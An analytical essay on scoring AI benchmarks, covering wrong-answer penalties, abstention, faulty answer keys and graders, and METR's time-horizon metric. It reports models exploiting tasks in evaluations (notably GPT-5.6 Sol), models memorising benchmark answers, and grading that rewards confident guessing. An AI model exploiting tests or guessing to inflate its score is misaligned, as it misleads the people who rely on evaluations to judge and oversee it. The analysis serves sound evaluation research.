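The studies that Frary reviews disagree on whether people leave blank only the items on which they would do no better than chance. In 1977 Cross and Frary had candidates answer the items they had left blank, and the candidates did better than chance. Their gains were related to their personalities. Rowley and Traub reported the same year that people who believe they know nothing about an item still beat chance. Angoff and Schrader, using large samples, concluded in 1984 that there was no reason to expect better than chance, but Albanese reanalysed their data two years later and found above-chance results in one phase of the study.

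Formula scoring improves measured reliability modestly, but the gain can be worth having. In two comparisons on medical exams, reliability was 0.72 and 0.74 with formula scoring, against 0.66 both times with number-right scoring. When the researchers kept only items close to the core of the course, the gap narrowed to 0.81 against 0.77 and 0.75 against 0.70. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, the first pair of gains is equivalent to making the test 32% and 47% longer, and the second pair 27% and 29%. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, had made a similar point about validity, that the loss from dropping formula scoring looks small as a correlation but can be substantial when expressed as test length. However, a simulation that Frary ran in 1982 showed no discernible gain in reliability or validity, and Frary judged the benefits and harms to be generally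 minimal.

Higher reliability is also limited evidence that a test measures knowledge better. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people, and a stable habit of guessing boldly makes the ranking more consistent too. If bold candidates regularly score a point or two higher than cautious ones with the same knowledge, reliability can rise while the test gets worse at measuring knowledge.

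In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) argue against penalties for wrong answers. When the penalty makes a blind guess break even on average, any partial knowledge makes guessing better than leaving a blank. A candidate who wants the highest expected score therefore never does worse by answering. The instruction to leave items blank lowers the expected scores of candidates who follow it too cautiously and never helps a rational one. Candidates also differ in their goals and in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorse number-right scoring, which counts only correct answers, because everyone should then answer every item and these differences matter less.

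A theoretical model described by the Paris School of Economics suggests that the best scoring rule depends on the length of the test. Lucky guesses do not average out on a short test, so rewarding blanks works better. They mostly average out on a long test, where an examiner learns more by pushing candidates to answer, even by penalising blanks. In this model, number-right and formula scoring estimate ability with similar errors.

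### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

The SAT, an American college admission test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, according to Business Insider's *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed*. That was the standard deduction for its five-option questions. The version introduced in 2016 has no deduction. The College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) explains that students should give their best answer to every question without fear of a penalty, and that the change removes test-taking strategies irrelevant to the skills being measured and helps students use their time efficiently. The College Board also cut the options from five to four because its research showed that the fifth added little. A blind guess therefore went from earning nothing on average to earning a quarter of a point.

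The College Board treats the decision to answer or leave a blank as a nuisance because its test is about reading and mathematics. For a language model that people consult about medicine or law, that decision matters in itself, since a model that invents a drug dose does more harm than one that admits it has no answer. Budescu and Bar-Hillel want to keep willingness to guess out of exam scores, but it may belong in the scores of some AI benchmarks.

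### Penalties on weighted items

When items are weighted by difficulty, the standard penalty no longer removes the reward for guessing unless it grows with the weight. The table shows the expected score from a blind guess on a four-option item of weight 3, and the chance of being right above which answering raises the expected score.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average gain from a blind guess | Standard deviation | Answering pays above |
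|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 25% |
| 3 | −1.50 | 2.60 | 50% |

On a four-option question worth three points, the usual deduction of a third of a point for a wrong answer removes only a third of the expected gain from blind guessing. The deduction has to be a full point, a third of the question's weight, for a blind guess to break even.

Luck still affects scores when guessing breaks even on average. A guess that wins w points with probability 1/k and otherwise loses w/(k − 1) has a mean of zero and a variance of w²/(k − 1), so tripling the weight multiplies the variance by nine.

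Suppose a test has 20 hard four-option items that neither of two models knows how to answer. Model A leaves them blank, and Model B guesses blindly. Model A also solves six easy items, worth one point each, that Model B leaves blank. If the hard items are also worth one point each and a wrong answer loses a third of a point, B needs at least 10 correct guesses to overtake A, which happens 1.4% of the time. If the hard items are worth three points each and a wrong answer loses one point, B needs only 7 and overtakes A 21% of the time. In both cases, B's guesses gain nothing on average.

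A guess adds less variance to the score when items have more options. With a weight of 3 and a matching penalty, the variance of a guess is 3 on four-option items and 1 on ten-option items. It is 0.09 on open questions that a guess gets right 1% of the time.

If models answer every item anyway, a matching penalty can make scoring slightly worse on a benchmark that mixes formats, because it gives the most guessable items extra influence on the ranking. The gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer grows from w to w·k/(k − 1), which is a third more for four-option items and almost nothing more for open ones.

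### Grading that rewards guessing by language models

Most AI benchmarks do not penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the software benchmark SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its grading guide may rate such a reply below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune and select models on such scores, and that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to stop it.

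Training experiments support the first half of this argument. *KARL* (2026) compares ways of rewarding a model during training on factual questions. When only correct answers earned a reward, models stopped abstaining. Existing methods that gave credit for abstaining made models abstain more but cut accuracy below that of the untrained model, and in one configuration the model soon abstained on every question. The reward rule therefore changes how often a model guesses, and it can lead to too much guessing or too much abstaining.

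Conclusions about training rewards apply less certainly to leaderboards. Developers can train models on a benchmark's own questions, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses a case in which GSM8K's questions were used this way. Otherwise, leaderboards influence models through developers' choices about which ones to build and release, and developers can resist that pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstains often, although abstaining lowered its accuracy on at least one well-known test.

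That test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in Nature, reports the results. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and did not answer the other 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate but made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. The original accuracy gap therefore reflected willingness to guess more than knowledge.

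The same figures can be used for a rough version of the test that Cross and Frary ran on people. GPT-5-mini answered an extra 61.7% of the questions when told to guess, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. So it had mostly abstained on questions it could not answer, as Lord's assumption requires. But SimpleQA has no answer options, so there is no fixed chance level to compare the 9% with.

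### Benchmarks that deduct for errors

Some recent benchmarks build the penalty into the score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Abstentions count as zero, and models are told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

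The resulting ranking differed clearly from the accuracy ranking. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with 4.8 points and an accuracy of 36%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but ranked above GPT-5, with an index of about −6 against about −10, calculated from the published error rates. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth.

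Scores have improved a lot since then, but the rankings by accuracy and by net score still differ. In the November 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong.

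Error rates alone are a poor substitute for a net score. In September 2026, an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. This rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that are not correct, so a model that declines almost every question does very well on it.

Penalties also separate models with the same accuracy. On *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the subjects correctly, but Llama gave false descriptions for 30.00% and Gemma for 58.67%. With one point deducted for each false description, Llama would score about 9 and Gemma about −20. *AbstentionBench* (2025) gives credit for abstaining when that is the appropriate response. Models with higher accuracy were not consistently better at abstaining, and larger Llama models did no better than smaller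 ones. Abstention therefore seems to be partly a separate ability, and a single score that combines it with knowledge has the same weakness as any score that merges two abilities.

Some graders also penalize errors in longer work. Artificial Analysis says its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every criterion.

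### Telling models the rule

A penalty cannot reduce guessing if models have no information about it. Kalai and colleagues (2025) therefore propose stating the rule in the prompt. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. They compare this to exams such as India's JEE and NEET, whose instructions state the marking scheme.

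The Nature study tested how much stating the rule matters. Four models answered SimpleQA first with no stated rule, then after being told that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule given | Net score, no rule given | Net score, rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
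| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 14 |

All four models did better when told the rule, GPT-5 and Grok 4 by far the most. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked last on accuracy. On net score, it ranked second without the rule and last with it. When models aren't told about the penalty, their net scores therefore partly reflect how cautious they are by default. The ranking itself deserves little weight, because the researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the models.

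Even when the prompt stated the rule, the models answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Jackson and colleagues found something similar with their own instruction, where all but one of their 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions and most lost points overall.

One argument for leaving the rule out is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Most people will get the model's default level of caution. But without the rule, the evaluator has to decide how bad a wrong answer is in each situation, and the model has to work it out from the question. A benchmark could reasonably report results both with and without the rule.

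### How large the penalty should be

The size of the penalty depends on a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does, and it can decide the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 has about 9 more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. Someone who checks every answer might choose a small penalty, while someone who acts on answers without checking them might choose a large one.

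Kalai and colleagues accept that any particular threshold may be "somewhat arbitrary", but argue that stating the rule makes this less serious, because a model that judges its own confidence well can adapt to each threshold and could in principle lead at all of them. They recommend testing several. This answers the complaint about fairness to the models, but the designers of a leaderboard with one headline number still have to choose a penalty or average over several.

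The choice of penalty matters more when hard items carry extra weight. To keep the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on an item of weight 3, a wrong answer has to deduct 3 points. Blind guessing among four options then loses 1.5 points on average, which should stop it. But suppose a model answers 20 such items, gets 8 right and cannot tell which ones. It scores 24 − 36 = −12, while a model that leaves all 20 blank scores 0. Weights meant to reward progress on hard problems therefore rank a model that solved eight of them below one that tried none. A one-point deduction would give the first model +12, but blind guessing would then lose nothing on average.

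When weights come from solve rates, a penalty that discourages guessing also raises the weights of hard items. Suppose 2 of 30 models can solve a four-option item and the rest guess at random. About 9 models get it right, so weighting by the inverse solve rate gives the item a weight of 3.3. If the penalty leads the other 28 to abstain, only 2 models get it right and the weight rises to 15. The deduction for a wrong answer then has to rise from about 1.1 points to 5 to keep the expected score of a blind guess at zero, and the scores of the few models that still guess vary much more.

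## Whether the hardest items are hard or faulty

Penalties for wrong answers and extra credit for hard items both depend on the answer key being right. If the key is wrong, a model loses points for answering correctly and gains them for making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. When nearly every model fails an item, the item may be very hard or its key may be wrong, and the table of results doesn't show which.

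### Why failure screens collect errors

If every chosen model has to fail an item for a failure screen to keep it, a sound item drops out as soon as one of them solves it. A faulty item tends to stay, because even a perfect model does not match a wrong key. Guo expresses the effect as a formula:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of the original items that are faulty, c is the share of those faulty items that survive the screen, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of surviving items that are faulty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and a screen keeps 40 of them along with 60 sound ones. Then π is 5%, c is 80%, f is 10%, and θ is 40%.

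Guo measured these shares on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs that each carry one of 1,000 object labels. Annotators have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could run any screen on them and count the wrong labels among the images that passed. Guo counted a label as wrong if annotators had not found the object it names in the picture. To filter the images, Guo used 103 publicly available image classifiers. Of these, 67 were trained on ImageNet's own labels, 22 match pictures to text, and 14 were pretrained on much larger collections.

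Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the quarter of the images that a single common classifier missed, and the 61% already mentioned among the 1,892 that 66 classifiers all missed. By the formula, this last group contained about 21% of the mislabelled images but under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time the number of images selected halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The other relabelling gives higher figures, 15.7% overall and 69% among the images that all 66 classifiers missed.

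Another 26% of the survivors were correctly labelled but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name an object in the picture and still get no credit. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers recognised, which is the kind of item the builder of a hard benchmark wants.

The effect was even stronger on CIFAR-10, a set of small images that classifiers label almost perfectly. Only 0.8% of its labels differ from the most common human judgement, but the strictest screens built from the most accurate classifiers left just 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. According to Guo, this is because these classifiers correctly classify almost every image with a correct label, so hardly any of those remain.

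Vendrow and colleagues found a similar pattern in fifteen older text benchmarks. On most of them, errors in the benchmark accounted for more than half of the models' failures. Faulty items therefore tend to make up a growing share of models' failures as the models improve.

Difficulty weighting has the same effect as a failure screen, but more gradually. Faulty items' share of the total weight is π, the fraction of items that are faulty, times their average weight, divided by the average weight of all items. In a failure screen every weight is 0 or 1, which gives Guo's formula. Suppose 5% of items are faulty, 10% of models match the wrong answer key on each faulty item, and 60% of models solve each sound item. Weighting by the inverse of the solve rate gives a faulty item a weight of 10 and a sound one 1.7, so the faulty 5% of items get 24% of the total weight. Under surprise weighting they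 get 19%.

### When the hardest items are sound

Selecting items that models get wrong does not always leave a benchmark full of errors. Guo had one annotator label 200 images from the released ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images the annotator could judge, 10% were mislabelled, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Depending on how many of the other 60 were mislabelled, the share for all 200 is between 7% and 37%. After screening out the images that models got right, ImageNet-A's builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many errors.

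The share of mislabelled items also depends on the details of the screen. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's rule to ImageNet's validation images, 24% of the images that passed were mislabelled, far below the 60% that the general pattern predicted. The rule made the classifier choose among only 200 kinds of object, which let fewer images through without selecting more strongly for mislabelled ones.

Human checking seems to have helped on AdVQA too. Its builders collected questions about images, kept the ones that fooled models, and removed those that annotators judged invalid. Annotators disagreed about the official answer to 10.5% of AdVQA's questions, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, a similar set whose questions were not chosen for fooling models.

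Among items that no model solves, the share of faulty ones also varies widely. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, and found 695 that no model solved. Manual checks confirmed defects in 27.8% of those (about 193), which were wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and graders that rejected correct answers written in a different form. The other 502 may just be hard. ZeroBench, which was designed so that every leading model would fail its questions, kept 96% of its items after all of Yuan and colleagues' filtering, which also removed easy items and items that models could solve without the image.

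Land and Bikel got the opposite result on seven other benchmarks, most of which ask a model to pick the better of two or more responses. All of the more than 100 generative models in their study failed the same 27 items. Land and Bikel judged 22 of these to be mislabelled and the other five to have no clear best answer.

Guo's formula helps explain the contrast. Choosing the better of two responses is usually easy enough that some model gets it right, so almost all the unsolved items are faulty. All 12 models can fail a difficult visual puzzle even when the answer key is right, so many sound items also go unsolved. An unsolved item is therefore much more likely to be faulty on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered than on one where they are still weak.

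### How corrected keys change scores and rankings

Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders filtered its questions against leading models, has had an unusually thorough check. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, combined reviews by outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and final decisions by internal reviewers. Of the 2,500 items, it kept 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left the remaining 689 unresolved. Some corrections changed only the written explanation, which does not affect the score. One answer key gave the wrong location in the brain for the damage causing a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements.

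Most of the models tested gained 7 to 10 points on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been corrected. These gains imply that the corrected items made up roughly a quarter of those scored.

Before the correction, the models got only 8% to 20% of these items right, compared with 20% to 40% on the whole benchmark. Afterward, they got 43% to 52% right, and every model did better on these items than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. The models' average solve rate on these items rose from 14% to 48%, so an item's weight under the inverse solve rate would fall from about 7 to about 2.

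Part of the gain could come from the role of AI models in the repairs, even though experts made the final decisions. The model that proposed corrections saw earlier models' answers to the same question, which could have pulled some new answer keys towards what models tend to say.

In Zhai and colleagues' results table, the corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. On the corrected items alone, however, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first, and DeepSeek-V3.2's gap to Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 11 points to 1.5. Difficulty weights calculated from the uncorrected results would have given these items extra influence on the ranking.

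Guo also found that corrections changed rankings little. According to the relabelling, 32% of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, another benchmark built with a failure screen, had no correct label. When Guo accepted only the objects that annotators had found, the best model's accuracy rose by one point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Accuracy rose so little because the best model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, where it had named objects that were not in the picture.

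Corrections can matter far more when models have similar scores. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second. Leading models solve nearly all of GSM8K's sound items, so a few dozen faulty ones can decide their ranking.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Faulty graders can have the same effect as wrong answer keys. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model's code changes count as a solution only if they pass hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removing those with problems.

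OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the task did not require. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

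OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, which were just over a quarter of the benchmark, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole set. Difficulty weighting would reward these tasks most. The 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

Some models passed flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details of a later release of the software, among them a parameter that the tests required but the description did not clearly ask for. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months.

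OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a third task from little more than its identifier. The examples cover only some tasks, but they show that models from three companies had seen parts of the benchmark in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark flawed.

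### Who earns the credit on a faulty item

If no model matches an item's wrong answer key, the item lowers every model's score equally and cannot change the ranking. The item distorts the ranking when a few models do match the key.

Some of them may be guessing. One GSM8K item that Land and Bikel found asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key is 150, and 240 is not among the options in the multiple-choice version. A model that works out the answer can't choose it, while a blind guesser matches the key a quarter of the time. In the earlier example, where faulty items have a weight of 10 and sound ones 1.7, a blind guess among four options on a faulty item earns 2.5 points on average, more than a correct answer to a sound item.

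A model can also match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. This is most likely when the mistake is easy to make, such as leaving out a step or misreading an ambiguous phrase.

Memorisation may be the most damaging case, because a model that has seen the answer key can match it on every faulty item. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B may be an example, since it matched suspected wrong keys unusually often. The table below extends the earlier example to a benchmark of 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty. The weighted score multiplies each item by the inverse of its solve rate.

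| Model | Sound items solved (of 950) | Wrong keys matched (of 50) | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model | 570 | 5 | 57.5% | 48.0% |
| Stronger model that matches no wrong keys | 665 | 0 | 66.5% | 53.2% |
| Typical model that memorised the wrong keys | 570 | 50 | 62.0% | 69.6% |

The stronger model beats the one that memorised the keys by 4.5 points on the plain score but loses to it by more than 16 on the weighted score. The example assumes that the other models rarely match the wrong keys. If many models had memorised them, the solve rates on those items would rise and their weights would fall, so this kind of weighting is most vulnerable when only one or two models have seen the answers.

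### Finding faulty items from the results

A wrong answer key can often be detected from how models of different ability score on the item. The chance of success normally rises with ability, but on a mislabelled item it may fall, because weak models sometimes pick the keyed option by chance while strong models converge on the true answer. When it falls, the item has negative discrimination in an IRT fit.

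Truong and colleagues show why a negative correlation between an item's results and the total score is suspicious. Treating a plain average as a complete summary of ability assumes the Rasch model, under which AI models that solve one item should be more likely to solve any other. Each item's results should therefore correlate positively with the total score. Truong and colleagues flagged items that broke this rule on nine benchmarks and had experts check them. In the best case, 84% of the flagged items were flawed. On GSM8K, their statistics found faulty items faster than simpler measures did, but no single statistic found them all.

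*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compared many such statistics on three sets of items that earlier reviewers had sorted into good and bad. Each figure in the table is the probability that a statistic ranks a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| How items are ranked | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU (five subjects) |
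|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 2PL difficulty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Lowest 2PL discrimination | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Weakest link to other items | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The last row is the statistic that Hardy and colleagues propose. It measures how well results on one item predict results on another, with a negative sign if success on one goes with failure on the other, and averages this over all pairs of items.

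The first row shows that the items with the highest estimated difficulty are disproportionately faulty. Weighting by difficulty would increase these items' influence, while weighting by discrimination would usually reduce it. The way items were chosen for review may bias the comparison, however. Some of the labels came from Truong and colleagues' reviews, which started from items with weak or negative correlations and so could favour correlation-based rankings. Others came from Vendrow and colleagues, who inspected only items that at least one model had missed, which could favour difficulty-based rankings.

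Land and Bikel estimated the ability of 114 models, then fitted two item response curves to each item. In one, strong models' chance of matching the answer key rises to 100%, and in the other it falls to zero. Their method flags an item if the falling curve fits better. Of the 200 most strongly flagged items, 95% were mislabelled. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Since the rest numbered more than 18,000, the method appears to have missed roughly four in ten faulty items.

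Simpler rankings also found many mislabelled items. Of the 200 items that the ten strongest models missed most often, 91.5% were mislabelled. When Land and Bikel counted all models' failures equally, which selects the items with the lowest solve rates, 73.5% were mislabelled. So on these benchmarks, roughly three-quarters of the items that would earn the most credit under solve-rate weights had a wrong label.

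These precision figures depend on GPT-5.4, which decided which labels were wrong after reading arguments from strong models on both sides. A mistake that strong models share could therefore count as a benchmark error. Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that does not rule out errors common to all the models. The method also needs many models. Precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

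All of these methods rely on disagreement, so they can miss an ambiguous question that every model reads as its author did, or a wrong answer key that most models have memorised.

### Sound items that look faulty

Accuracy can fall as models get stronger on a sound item with a tempting wrong option, just as it can on a mislabelled one, because strong models choose that option while weak ones guess at random. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 questions they used from GPQA Diamond, a set that experts wrote and other experts checked. They treated the six as sound and think tempting wrong options explain the flags. They conclude that results alone cannot separate the two cases, so flagged items should be reviewed without being relabelled automatically.

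If a new model is the first to answer a difficult question correctly, and every other strong model gives the same wrong answer, the question looks mislabelled. Deleting such questions automatically would deny the new model credit for avoiding the shared mistake, and the benchmark would lose evidence of the progress that difficulty weighting aims to reward.

Sound items that test an unusual skill can also look faulty. Truong and colleagues show that if a benchmark measures several skills that tend to go together, and no skill makes any item harder, every pair of items should correlate positively. The correlation may be weak, though, and estimates from few models are noisy. If an item's true correlation with the total is 0.1 and the data come from 50 models, the estimate will be negative about a quarter of the time. When a skill makes some items harder, as with the safety items that reward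 answering harmless requests, a sound item's true correlation with the total can be negative. Hardy and colleagues recommend running the analysis separately within each topic when a test covers very different abilities.

Yuan and colleagues' audit suggests that a crude rule could remove many sound items. After discarding easy items and those that did not need the image, they used five simple rules to flag suspicious ones, such as items that every model failed or on which models gave many different answers. The rules flagged 5,477 of the remaining 8,831 items. A panel of five AI models and then human reviewers confirmed problems in only 1,569 of them, so deleting everything flagged would have removed about 3,900 items that the reviews left in place. The panel may have made mistakes, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can share blind spots.

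Careful checking can leave a benchmark that is both hard and sound, though often a much smaller one. Guo started with 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed and kept only the 444 that both relabellings agreed showed nothing but the labelled object. Classifiers that had played no part in the selection got 44% of these right, compared with 22% of the full 5,735, so the checked set was still difficult. People can check photographs quickly, so a builder could check every item that would receive a large weight. Research-level questions are much harder to check (Zhai and colleagues' experts could not settle 689 items), and they are often the ones that difficulty weighting would count most.

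## How exploiting a test pays under difficulty-based scoring

Even with correct answer keys, a model can pass a sound item without solving it as intended. METR's time horizon is probably the best-known score that places AI models on a scale of difficulty. It is useful for studying how much such exploits can raise a score, because METR has published one model's result with the exploits treated in three different ways.

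### The time horizon as a score

For each AI model, Kwa and colleagues fit the curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(θ − b)))

where P is the chance of success on a task, b is the logarithm of the time people need for it, θ is the logarithm of the AI model's time horizon, and β is the slope. With logarithms to base 2, one unit of b is a doubling of human time. This is the 2PL curve with human times in place of estimated difficulties and a slope that belongs to the AI model instead of the item.

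The logarithm of the likelihood is

ln L = βθ · Σ yᵢ − β · Σ bᵢyᵢ − Σ ln(1 + e^(β(θ − bᵢ)))

The last sum covers every task, passed or failed, so it does not depend on the results. The results enter only through Σ yᵢ, the number of successes, and Σ bᵢyᵢ, the sum of the log-lengths of the tasks the AI model solved. Two AI models with the same totals get the same time horizon, even if they solved different tasks.

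In practice both totals are weighted. METR runs each task six times, and the fit weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family (a group of similar tasks). A pass on a task that is alone in its family therefore counts three times as much as a pass on a task from a family of nine.

If all AI models shared one slope, only their weighted number of successes would distinguish them, as in the Rasch model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a shared slope on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

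### When long tasks earn extra credit

Suppose a suite has ten tasks that take people one hour and ten that take eight hours. Model A solves 14 of them, nine one-hour tasks and five eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is eight hours. Model B also solves 14, but eight are one-hour tasks and six are eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so its fitted curve doesn't drop to 50% until 19 hours. If the horizon is instead set at 80% success, the order reverses, with A at 2.2 hours and B at one hour.

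B gains this much only because the suite has nothing longer than eight hours. If ten 64-hour tasks were added, a model that solved nine one-hour tasks, five eight-hour tasks and one 64-hour task would have a time horizon of eight hours. Swapping one of its one-hour successes for a second 64-hour success would leave that time horizon unchanged.

For small changes, one more success on a task of log-length b raises θ in proportion to

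1 + (b − m)(θ − m) / s²

Here m and s² are the mean and variance of the tasks' log-lengths, with each task weighted by P(1 − P), so that tasks on which the model's success is uncertain count most. If the time horizon is at m, every success earns the same. Successes on long tasks earn more if the horizon is above m, as it is when the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and less if it is below m.

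Critics of METR's plot complained in 2025 that the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models' time horizons had reached. They also found that overall accuracy and a fixed slope could nearly reproduce the time horizons. This suggests that solving the hardest tasks raised the time horizon little more than solving easier ones, as the formula predicts when the time horizon is near the middle of the informative tasks. But exploits can still raise a model's time horizon a lot, because each additional success has a large effect when few tasks are near that length. With Model A's slope held fixed, three more successes on any tasks in the two-length suite would raise its time horizon from 8 to 21 hours.

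The benefit of exploiting a test also depends on where a model stands on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. A small gain, whether from skill or an exploit, could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder.

### GPT-5.6 Sol counted three ways

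In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected exploits more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, each treating the exploits differently.

| Treatment of detected exploits | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
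| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | beyond 270 hours | none published |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the exploits left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

These figures reflect two problems. The first is the shortage of long tasks, which makes the estimate uncertain even if no exploit counts as a success. The first interval already spans a factor of eight. In the two-length suite, one more honest success on an eight-hour task would raise Model A's time horizon from 8 to 13 hours, and one fewer would lower it to 5.8. The second problem is the exploits themselves, which have a larger effect when there are few long tasks. Suppose Model A exploits three of the eight-hour tasks it would otherwise have failed, and three of the 64-hour tasks if the suite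 has any.

| Suite | Exploits as failures | Exploits left out | Exploits as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 1-hour and ten 8-hour tasks | 8 hours | 35 hours | 280 hours |
| The same plus ten 64-hour tasks | 8 hours | 14 hours | 41 hours |

Three exploits in the smaller suite multiply the time horizon by 35, much as in METR's figures for Sol. In the larger suite, six exploits multiply it by about five. Adding long tasks therefore removes most of the exaggeration in this example, but a model with a time horizon of 8 hours without exploits still appears to have one of 41 hours.

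The 80% time horizon is less sensitive, since it usually falls within the range of the tasks. In the smaller suite, the three exploits raise it from 2.2 to 8 hours, less than fourfold.

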